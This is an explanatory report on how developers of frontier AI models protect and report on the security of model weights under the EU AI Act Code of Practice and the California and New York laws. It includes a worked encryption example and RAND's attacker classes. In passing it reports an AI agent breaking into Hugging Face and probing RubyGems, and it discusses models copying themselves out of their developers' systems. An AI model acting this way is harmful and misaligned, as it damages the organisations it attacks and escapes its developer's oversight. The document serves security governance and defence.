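# Reporting Security Assessments of General-Purpose AI Models: Protection of Weights, Infrastructure and Access

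## What is protected, and which laws require a report

A security assessment report for an AI model describes how its developer protects it against theft, tampering and unauthorised use. The most important reports cover the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Few companies can afford to build such a model. Someone who steals one avoids that expense and also gains any dangerous abilities it has, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. The European Union's AI Act has required companies to protect these models since August 2025. California has required large developers to publish their security practices since January 2026, and New York will follow on 1 January 2027.

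### Weights, and where the copies are

The asset to protect is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them using enormous amounts of text and other data until the model's outputs are useful. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a weight in nearly the same way, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. EU documents call weights "parameters". Nearly everything the developer paid for ends up in these numbers, which are stored in ordinary files. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours.

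A working company needs many copies of the weights, so it cannot simply lock the file in a vault. A training cluster, thousands of specialised chips working together, saves the weights to storage at intervals so that a hardware failure does not erase weeks of work. A save from late in training may be nearly as good as the finished model. To serve customers, the company loads the weights into inference servers, the machines that run the model, often in several data centres. Cloud partners that sell the model to their own customers may run it on hardware the developer does not own. Researchers make further copies to test and retrain, and in a careless company some of those end up on staff machines.

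A thief needs one of these copies and enough hardware to run it. Most of the developer's protections against harmful use, including the filters that check requests and answers, the account checks and the logs, are separate from the weights and stay on the developer's servers. Training the model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a nerve agent, changes the weights themselves, so a stolen copy includes that training. But whoever holds the weights can train the model further to remove the refusals. The EU's Code of Practice for these models, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists such fine-tuning attacks among the pressures that a developer's safety measures should withstand. The developer also cannot see a stolen copy or switch it off, although it can close a customer's account in minutes.

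### Theft, intrusion, misuse and distillation

People use "stealing a model" for several different events, and the defences against them have little in common.

Theft of weights means that someone obtains a copy of the file without permission. In January 2024 a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Such leaks are one reason why a developer has to account for every copy of the weights, including those held by customers.

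An intruder who gains access to a running model without taking its weights can use it only until someone notices and cuts off access. In 2024, the security firm Sysdig described a case in which attackers used stolen cloud credentials to run language models at the account holders' expense. It would be worse for a developer if an intruder reached an unreleased model inside the company, where the usual filters may be off.

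Misuse by a customer involves no break-in at the developer. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in attempts to break into about thirty organisations. The group reached the model through Anthropic's own service, and the harm came from how it used the model.

Distillation means training a rival model on the outputs of an existing one. The rival model learns to behave like the original, but its weights are different, and no file leaves the original developer's systems. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

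The Code covers security mitigations in Commitment 6, which lists unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft. Customer misuse falls under Commitment 5, on what the Code calls safety mitigations. Examples include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. "Misuse safeguards" is a plainer name for these measures, which limit harmful use through the developer's own service. Commitment 5 also counts initially withholding the weights from public download as a safety mitigation. This makes sense because withholding the weights is the company's decision about what to publish, whereas security mitigations prevent others from releasing them without authorisation.

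Distillation fits neither commitment well. Commitment 6 does not mention it, and a distiller may hold a paid account in good standing. Distillation through fraudulent accounts could be called unauthorised access, but encrypting the stored weights does not prevent it. Limiting how much one account can extract and detecting accounts that work together do help, but both are misuse-prevention measures.

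Misuse safeguards depend on security far more than the reverse. A developer can repair a failed filter while the weights stay safe, but once the weights leak, no filter constrains whoever has the copy. So a developer's claims about its misuse safeguards hold only as long as its security holds.

### The European duty

The AI Act applies its security duty to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the definition of a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems. The European Commission's *general purpose ai obligations under ai act* uses the working rule that a model qualifies if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP,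 single arithmetic steps) to train.

Systemic risk is a narrower term. Article 3(65), quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, ties it to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. The European Commission defines systemic risks more briefly as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

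In practice, training compute mostly determines which models are covered. Under the July 2026 text of Article 51, which appears in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission can also designate a model by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code wrote in 2025 that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would face these duties, but that by some estimates hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. The Commission says the threshold is under review.

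For a model that qualifies, Article 55(1)(d) requires the provider to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Article does not define "adequate", list the attackers to protect against, or require a security report. The reporting duty in point (c) concerns serious incidents. Article 53 requires technical documentation, which the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for these models) can request, but the contents it specifies are training, testing and evaluation results.

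The Model Report comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025 and credited to Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the chapter. A company that signs the Code commits to giving the AI Office this report when it places a model on the market, and the report must describe the company's security mitigations, among much else. Signing is voluntary, but under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The Code's objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, and only a harmonised standard, once one exists, brings a presumption of conformity.

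*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code of Practice. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta did not sign any of it. Meta must still protect any model above the threshold to the same standard as the others, but it has not committed to describing that protection in a Model Report.

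These duties carried no penalties in their first year. That changed on 2 August 2026, days after an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The AI Office can now request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, 3% is €300 million.

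The EU also amended the AI Act a week before enforcement began. The amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and the consolidated text of the same date still contains Article 55(1)(d).

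The European Union's Omnibus amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets AI Office officials enter a company's premises within the Union, copy records and question staff. These new powers apply to AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. The Commission's authority over the model itself rests on other provisions. In a separate implementing regulation, the Commission cites Article 92 for its power to evaluate general-purpose models. The Omnibus therefore probably does not give the Commission the right to inspect the rooms where a company keeps its weights.

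### What Commitment 6 covers

Commitment 6 expands the single line of Article 55(1)(d) into requirements a security team can plan around. Signatories commit to protecting their models and physical infrastructure throughout the model lifecycle, so that the risks of unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft stay acceptable. The lifecycle begins during development, so a partly trained model in a cluster's storage is already covered. Its protection can be weaker than the finished model's, because the Code lets a company phase in mitigations as the model's capabilities grow. Signatories must also name the attackers they plan for.

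The company may stop protecting a model once it publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. A model that has been taken off sale but kept on an archive disk is as easy to run as before, and Commitment 6 continues to cover it until the company wipes the disk.

The only exemption from Commitment 6 is for models whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reason is probably that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is already freely available. A closed model can therefore become exempt without any action by its developer, when another company publishes the weights of a more capable model.

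"Inferior" is also hard to apply, and Commitment 6 contains no test for it. Suppose a closed model is worse than the best downloadable one at mathematics and programming but better at planning laboratory work with viruses. A comparison of average scores would exempt it, but it should not be exempt given the risk that the Code exists to manage. The Code's recitals favour this stricter answer, since they direct signatories to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A cautious company would compare the models separately on each dangerous capability.

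The exemption is also only in the Code, not in Article 55(1)(d). A provider whose model still counts as posing systemic risk must therefore provide adequate protection whatever others have put online, though "adequate" presumably requires rather less in that case.

### California and New York

The American laws, by contrast, require a company to publish how it protects its models and hold it to what it published, but they don't set a level of protection.

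SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These companies must publish a framework on their websites describing how they approach ten subjects. The seventh is how they use cybersecurity to prevent people inside or outside the company from altering or transferring "unreleased model weights" without permission.

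SB 53 does not define "unreleased", but the term probably covers the weights of a model that customers already use through an online service, because those weights have never left the company. The statute also has a separate word, "deploy", for making a model available to others, yet this clause uses "unreleased" instead of "undeployed". If the clause covered only undeployed models, a developer could stop describing its security on launch day, just as the model becomes most widely known.

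A large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can pursue the penalty, and statements made reasonably and in good faith are not penalized. The rule is weak because a vague framework is hard to violate. The $1 million maximum is also small compared with 3% of a large developer's turnover.

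SB 53 requires developers to report only some thefts of model weights. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration (moving them out of the systems where they belong), counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Secretly copying a frontier model does not by itself trigger that clause. The law's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition that also includes damage to or loss of property.

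New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), as amended, closely follows California's law. The governor signed the first version on 19 December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law and the same clause on unreleased weights. New York developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while California developers need only describe how they "approach" it. It is hard to predict whether a court would treat that difference as meaningful. The clearer differences are the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the penalty, which rises to $3 million after a first violation.

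The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced thresholds based on the cost of computing with a $500 million revenue test, lowered the penalties and set up an oversight office (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). As in California, unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts as an incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury.

As of early December 2026, California's law is in force and New York's takes effect in a few weeks. New York has opened its registration portal, and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, introduces independent compliance audits, which neither California nor New York has, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In May 2026, Senator Gounardes,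 who sponsored the amended RAISE text, introduced a bill in the New York State Senate that would require the state to write minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028. The RAISE Act contains no such minimum, so a developer that describes weak protection of its weights can still comply if the description is accurate and detailed.

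## What a security assessment report must contain

California and New York leave the contents of a security description largely to the developer, but the Code is more specific. In Commitment 7, Samwald and colleagues list what goes into the Model Report. The security part, point (3) of Measure 7.3, has four items in about 90 words. Other measures add material on the decision to release, outside reviews, updates and delivery to the AI Office. Small companies may give less detail. A developer may also write one report for several models if nobody could understand the protections of one without reference to the others. This will often be true for security, since a developer usually keeps its models on the same systems.

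### The four items of Measure 7.3(3)

A report must describe the Security Goal, the developer's statement of which attackers it intends its security mitigations to withstand. The rest of the security description depends on this goal, because the same protections may be adequate against a small criminal group but inadequate against a foreign intelligence service. A goal is useless if the developer could never fail to meet it. For example, a developer whose goal is to "protect against sophisticated threats" can respond to any breach by saying that the attacker was more sophisticated than those it had in mind.

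The developer must then describe all the security mitigations it has implemented. Appendix 4 of the Code sets the minimum, which is 25 objectives in five groups. It lists a measure for achieving each objective.

| Part of Appendix 4 | Number of objectives | An example, with its listed measure |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General security | 4 | Reduce the risk that attackers exploit software flaws: regular updates |
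| 4.2 Protection of unreleased weights | 6 | Account for every stored copy: a secure internal registry of devices and locations |
| 4.3 Interfaces with access to the weights | 4 | Reduce the risk of exfiltration: hardened interfaces, for example with limits on output rate |
| 4.4 Insider threats | 4 | Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out: sandboxes around models |
| 4.5 Assurance | 7 | Find gaps in network and physical access: frequent red-teaming (staged attacks by testers) |

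These 25 mitigations are a minimum, because Measure 6.2 requires appropriate mitigations "including" those in Appendix 4, and the glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum. A developer whose Security Goal covers strong attackers may have to implement and describe many more.

For each protection still being implemented, the report should also give the share in place on a stated date. The Code lets a developer phase in protections as a model becomes more capable, so some may be only partly installed on release day. If the company writes only that it "is rolling out" a protection, the reader cannot tell whether it covers 5% of the servers or 95%.

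The Code requires a description of how the protections meet the Security Goal, because a list of them does not show that they do. For example, encrypting stored weights protects them from someone who steals a disk, but not from an engineer whose account can load the decrypted weights into a server's memory. To make the case properly, a developer has to identify the routes that each attacker in its goal could use and name what blocks each route, although the Code does not prescribe this or any other method.

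The Code requires the developer to report how far its mitigations align with international standards or other relevant guidance. Its one example is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND that proposes five levels of protection. The developer only has to report the extent of alignment, so it can comply by writing that its mitigations align partly or barely. A claim of alignment also needs to state which systems it covers, because a certificate for a company's general information security might include its offices and payroll system but leave out the training cluster.

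The last of the four items applies when a developer departs from a measure listed in Appendix 4. The developer must then justify how its alternative achieves the same objective. Measure 6.2 accepts that a company's organisation or digital infrastructure may make a listed measure unsuitable, but explaining why the measure is unsuitable does not show that the alternative achieves its objective.

Some listed measures are qualified by "as appropriate", which makes departures hard to identify. One is confidential computing, which protects the weights inside isolated hardware while a processor is using them. A developer that decides the measure is not appropriate can argue that it has not departed from anything and does not need to justify the omission. The glossary weakens this argument because it defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so the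 omission is defensible only if the measure would be unsuitable or unnecessary. A careful developer would explain the omission in its report anyway, because Measure 10.1 requires it to keep track of its key mitigation decisions and show them to the AI Office on request.

### Release decisions, outside reviews and updates

Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and to explain how it decided to proceed. Measure 7.2 does not mention security, but the justification should cover it, because any argument that rests on misuse safeguards fails once the weights leak. The report should state that such an argument depends on keeping the weights secure.

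The developer must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For security, the obvious condition is theft of the weights. Other conditions could include a newly discovered flaw in the processors that separate one customer's work from another's, a move to a new hosting partner, or a sharp improvement in the hacking capabilities of publicly available models, which would let weaker attackers carry out stronger attacks.

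The conditions a developer lists here affect when it must later update its Model Report. Measure 7.6 requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, and the first example of such grounds is that a listed condition has come about. A developer that lists "moving weights to a new cloud provider" has therefore committed itself to an update when it moves them, but it could dispute the need for one if it had not listed the move.

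The other examples of grounds for an update include changes in the model's capabilities or use, serious incidents, and near misses, which are events that could have become serious incidents. An intrusion stopped just short of the weights would probably count as a near miss. Weakened security alone is not among the examples, which is odd because Measure 1.3 treats weakened security mitigations as a reason to reassess the developer's Framework, the document that describes its general procedures for managing systemic risk.

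Developers must also send an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip this update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do, and what tools and access it has) have not changed since the last report. A developer could therefore rebuild the storage system around an unchanged model without having to send a scheduled update. Each update must include a version number and a log of what changed and why, so the AI Office can check whether a protection described in an earlier report has been removed. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the update before it releases the change.

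Measure 7.3(4) also requires the report to describe at a high level how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including new or materially updated security mitigations for future versions and more advanced models. Read strictly, this does not cover overdue repairs to the current model's protections. The company should still include these repairs and their due dates, because a regulator would probably most want to follow up on them.

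Measure 7.5 also requires information on anything about the model that materially changes the risk landscape. One of its examples is a training technique that makes it more practical to split training across distant sites. Such a technique makes the weights harder to protect because more sites hold copies of them.

Measure 7.4 requires the developer to supply any available report from an independent security review, as far as confidentiality allows, and lets the reviewers keep control over publication of their findings. The Code is laxer about these reviews than about outside testing of a model's abilities. A developer that used no outside evaluator for those tests must show that it met one of the conditions for not using one. No such duty applies to security reviews, and Appendix 4.5 calls for them only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A developer that judges its own expertise adequate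 can therefore send the AI Office a report that neither includes an outside review nor explains why there is none.

Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law (public summaries follow different rules). The developer must provide updates within five business days of approving them. It can deliver a report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report need only contain the material under Measures 7.2 and 7.5. It can omit everything in Measure 7.3(3), so a model can be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office receives a description of how the developer protects the weights.

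### Incident reports

In a Model Report, a developer argues that its protections will hold. In an incident report, which Commitment 9 of the Code covers, it gives an account of a particular failure. Measure 9.2 has nine items, and the initial report must cover seven of them:

- the start and end dates
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the material available on the model's involvement
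- what the company has done or intends to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The final report adds a root cause analysis, including any mitigations that failed or were circumvented. It also adds any patterns from monitoring that may be connected with the incident, such as data on near misses.

A company must file its initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and Measure 9.3 expressly includes exfiltration of weights, whether by a person or by the model itself. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The duty also covers suspected incidents if the suspicion is reasonably likely to be true. If a company becomes aware on 1 March that someone has probably copied its weights,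 it must report by 6 March. If it files on 6 March and the matter is still unresolved, it must file an intermediate report by 3 April and at least every four weeks after that. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

The five days run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which can be well after the event. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems on 16 July 2026 and that OpenAI revealed its own agents' role on 21 July. Under Measure 9.3, the five days run from the date OpenAI first learned or reasonably suspected that its models were responsible.

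The Code defines exfiltration broadly to include access to weights in their secure storage as well as their transfer out of it, so an intruder who merely opens the files triggers the duty. Measure 9.3 is awkwardly drafted because it applies when the involvement of the company's model "led to" the breach, whereas in an ordinary theft the model is only the thing stolen. The better reading is that ordinary theft counts, because the definition expressly includes access or transfer by an "unauthorised actor". This makes the Code much stricter about theft than the laws of California and New York.

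It is less clear how serious a breach must be before a company has to report it, and companies seem to be reading the duty narrowly. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in but filed no formal report on an earlier episode. Independent researchers said that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew of the episode and was in contact with the company. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but say that future incidents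 may not be.

Informal contact does not replace a formal report. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said just before enforcement began that both companies had told them of their models' break-ins before the public knew. A briefing may reach the regulator faster than a form, but it does not oblige the company to produce a root cause analysis, the part of a formal report most useful for checking a Model Report. If a developer told the AI Office in March that only authorised machines could obtain its encryption keys, and a root cause analysis in June traces a theft to an unauthorised machine, the March report was wrong or had gone out of date. A serious incident is also a ground for updating the Model Report.

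A company can write a useful analysis only if it already keeps the necessary records. The Code's recitals warn that information leading up to an incident may be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time anyone notices. Developers may hesitate to put a failure in writing, but the recitals state that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, compares this principle to data breach notification under EU privacy law, where a report does not automatically lead to sanctions. It cautions that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

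### A worked entry: encryption of stored weights

Northmere, an invented developer, encrypts its stored weights and keeps the keys on hardware security modules (HSMs), separate tamper-resistant devices that hold keys for many computers. The measure listed in Appendix 4.2 is encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys for a single computer. HSMs are a sensible choice for a company that stores weights in hundreds of places, because it can control and record the use of keys centrally. Northmere must still justify departing from the listed measure, even if its own arrangement is better.

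An inadequate entry might read: "Northmere encrypts all model weights at rest with industry-standard encryption. It manages the keys in certified hardware security modules with strict access controls."

Security pages on company websites often read like this. The entry omits the fact that the Code lists a different device, so it lacks the required justification. Readers cannot tell from "industry-standard" whether the encryption reaches 256 bits. The word "all" is false, as the fuller entry below shows, though whoever wrote it may have believed it.

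| Field | Adequate entry | Status under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Prevent unauthorised access to stored weights (part of Appendix 4.2, objective 3). Within the Security Goal, this control addresses outside attackers and staff who can reach the storage systems. | Required here, because Northmere must justify a departure against the objective |
| Control | Northmere encrypts weight files with 256-bit AES, a widely used cipher. Each file has its own key. A master key, which never leaves the HSMs, encrypts the file keys. | Required |
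| Justification for the departure | Like a TPM, an HSM keeps the master key inside protected hardware. It unlocks a file key only for machines on an authorised list and logs every request. A stolen disk or copied file is therefore unreadable elsewhere. | Required |
| Coverage | 409 of the 412 storage locations in the weight registry on 1 October 2026, backups included. | Good practice |
| Test | From 14 to 25 September, an internal team that does not run the storage systems scanned all 412 locations for unencrypted weights, tried to open 40 copied files on an outside machine, and requested keys from 25 unauthorised machines. | Good practice |
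| Result | The team found unencrypted weights at three locations. It could open none of the copied files. The HSMs refused 24 key requests and granted one, from a retired server that was still on the authorised list. Northmere removed the server on 26 September, and the HSMs refused a repeat request two days later. | Good practice |
| Exceptions | Three temporary stores in one training cluster hold unencrypted weights for up to 40 minutes after each save. Only machines in that cluster can connect to them. Northmere plans to encrypt them by 30 November 2026. | Probably required, since unencrypted copies are a further departure |
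| Remaining risk | Anyone who controls an authorised server can obtain file keys and read the weights. The HSMs do not check what software a server is running, which a TPM can help to do. The scan could not find copies missing from the registry. | Good practice |

The adequate entry is more embarrassing for Northmere than the inadequate one, but much more useful to the AI Office. The line about the retired server is the most informative. It shows that the test was rigorous enough to find a problem, and it points to a weakness in how Northmere maintains its authorised list, which an official can ask about. The exception is the least convincing part, because restricting connections to one cluster does not protect the weights from someone already inside that cluster. The AI Office might not accept this restriction as an adequate alternative, even for two months, but Northmere disclosed the gap,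 so the office can object.

Northmere could leave out every row marked as good practice and still have a strong claim to have complied with Measure 7.3(3). The Code does require the testing, since Appendix 4.5 commits developers to obtaining assurance that their mitigations meet the Security Goal. Measure 7.3(3) does not expressly require them to report the results, although "how the mitigations meet the Security Goal" could be read to include them. It more clearly omits remaining risk. Measure 7.3(2) requires developers to describe the limitations of safety mitigations, such as filters and refusal training, but Measure 7.3(3) has no such requirement for security mitigations. Similarly, Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep a detailed description of their safety mitigations ready for the AI Office, but for security they need only keep track of their measures and key decisions.

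Confidentiality probably does not explain this difference. Describing a protection's weak points would help a thief, but the Model Report goes to the AI Office, which must treat it as confidential, and developers can send it through a secure channel. They already have to describe all their protections in that report.

### No common format, score or stated confidence

Two developers can both satisfy Measure 7.3(3) with reports that nobody could compare. One might organise its report by attacker and count protected servers, while the other follows the headings of Appendix 4 and counts protected data centres. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form for the Transparency chapter but no form for the Safety and Security chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving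 general-purpose AI models* (2025) records that the Commission published a template for incident reports in November 2025. Developers can use that template to report a theft of weights, but they have no form for describing how they prevent theft.

The Model Report also covers evaluations of biological risk. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, found that these evaluations are hard to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Security descriptions will probably be even harder to compare, because developers' computer systems differ more than their model tests do.

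The lack of a score was deliberate. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators (measurable targets) and told readers not to expect any in the final version. It sharpened the reporting commitments instead. A good argument for this choice is that a score can mislead readers. A developer that achieves 24 of the 25 objectives in Appendix 4 would score 96%, even if the missing one is control over who can copy the weights. The drawback is that readers must then rely on the written description, and the Code does little to stop a developer from writing a vague one. A standard table like Northmere's would avoid most of this problem without combining unlike objectives into a single score.

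A developer also does not have to state how confident it is that its protections meet the Security Goal. One security chief may think there is a 95% chance that the protections would hold against the named attackers for a year, and another may put it at 60%, yet both can write that the mitigations meet the goal. The drafters did address uncertainty elsewhere, since developers must explain uncertainties about how people will use a model and may give probability distributions when they estimate how soon they will have a model in a higher risk tier. A probability that security will hold would be rough, and developers have little data to base it on. But the AI Office could use even a rough figure to decide which Model Reports to examine first, and a developer that had to write one down might think harder about the weak points in its own case.

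Some of these gaps could close without a new law. The chapter drafters' statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces alongside the chapter, recommends regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in the meantime. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that is meant to make their application of the Code consistent. The taskforce could agree on a shared template for the security section.

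For now, the AI Office can ask for what a report leaves out. It has held technical discussions with developers since 2025, and the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls these its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. In late August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, which *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. One set concerned safety and security. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission wanted evidence about measures to prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model.

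The Commission has not named the recipients of those requests. The Model Reports it held may not have contained enough evidence, or some requests may have gone to companies that never signed the Code and so had sent no Model Report. Either way, a developer must answer a formal request more strictly than it must write a Model Report. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that each request must specify the information required and set a deadline, and that an incomplete or misleading answer can itself bring a fine.

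## The security goal: which attackers the developer plans for

Nobody can check a claim that weights are "secure" until the developer says which attackers they are secure against. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, gives rough estimates of how likely attackers of five strengths are to succeed with each of 38 methods against an average technology company that has only basic protections. One method is to find and exploit a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about. RAND gives an amateur at most a 20% chance of getting closer to the weights this way, a criminal syndicate 60% to 80%, and a leading state more than 80%.

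These chances are for a single operation. If each operation has a 15% chance of success, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of ten independent operations will succeed. A developer therefore has to consider how many attackers of each kind will try, as well as how capable they are.

### The Code's minimum and RAND's five classes

In Measure 6.1, Samwald and colleagues require the Security Goal to cover "non-state external threats", "insider threats" and "other expected threat actors", so a company cannot plan only for amateurs. The company must also consider the current and expected capabilities of its models when setting the goal. A goal that suits this year's model may be too weak for next year's, and some protections take years to build.

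The Code's glossary defines non-state external threats as hostile operations by non-state actors roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These attackers already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the target.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level of the same number.

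| Class and RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
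| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

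The Code's definition matches the outside attackers in OC3 almost word for word, with euros in place of dollars. The important difference is that the Code's definition excludes attackers who work for a state. RAND classifies operations by their resources and treats its category titles as examples, so OC3 includes a ten-person team from an intelligence service with $1 million to spend. A criminal gang with 40 members and €5 million is also outside the Code's definition, because it is too large. The Security Goal has to cover either group only if it counts as an "other expected" attacker.

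In RAND's table, an OC4 operation has a budget of $100,000 per person for a year, which would pay for little beyond salaries. This budget excludes the tools the state already has, and RAND warns that reusing them costs a state far less than developing them did. A developer therefore cannot rule out OC4 by showing that the tools needed to break in would cost $20 million to develop.

Headcounts may also become a poor guide to an attacker's capability as AI agents take over more hacking work. Both RAND and the Code describe operations "comparable to" a number of professionals, so one criminal whose agents can do the work of ten experts should count as ten. A developer that uses RAND's classes should say it reads them this way. It should also treat RAND's success estimates as dated, since they describe what attackers could do in 2024.

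RAND's classes measure how well an attacker can break in, but not what the attacker could do with the weights afterwards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a different scheme from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that grades attackers on their skills in AI research, training and adapting models, and biology. A security team needs RAND's kind of classification to choose its defences. To decide which thefts would matter most, it also needs to know which attackers could use the stolen model.

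A security goal can describe the attacker precisely and still be vague about how likely the defences are to hold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that RAND quantifies the attacker's people, time and money, but says only that a system at a given level can "likely" thwart most such attacks. A stated probability would be more precise.

### Who counts as an insider

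The Code's definition of insider threats covers hostile operations by people, AI models or AI systems with access to the organisation's sensitive resources. The examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and a model that copies itself out of the organisation's systems. The definition also covers accidental leaks, so it includes an engineer who uploads weights to a public folder by mistake.

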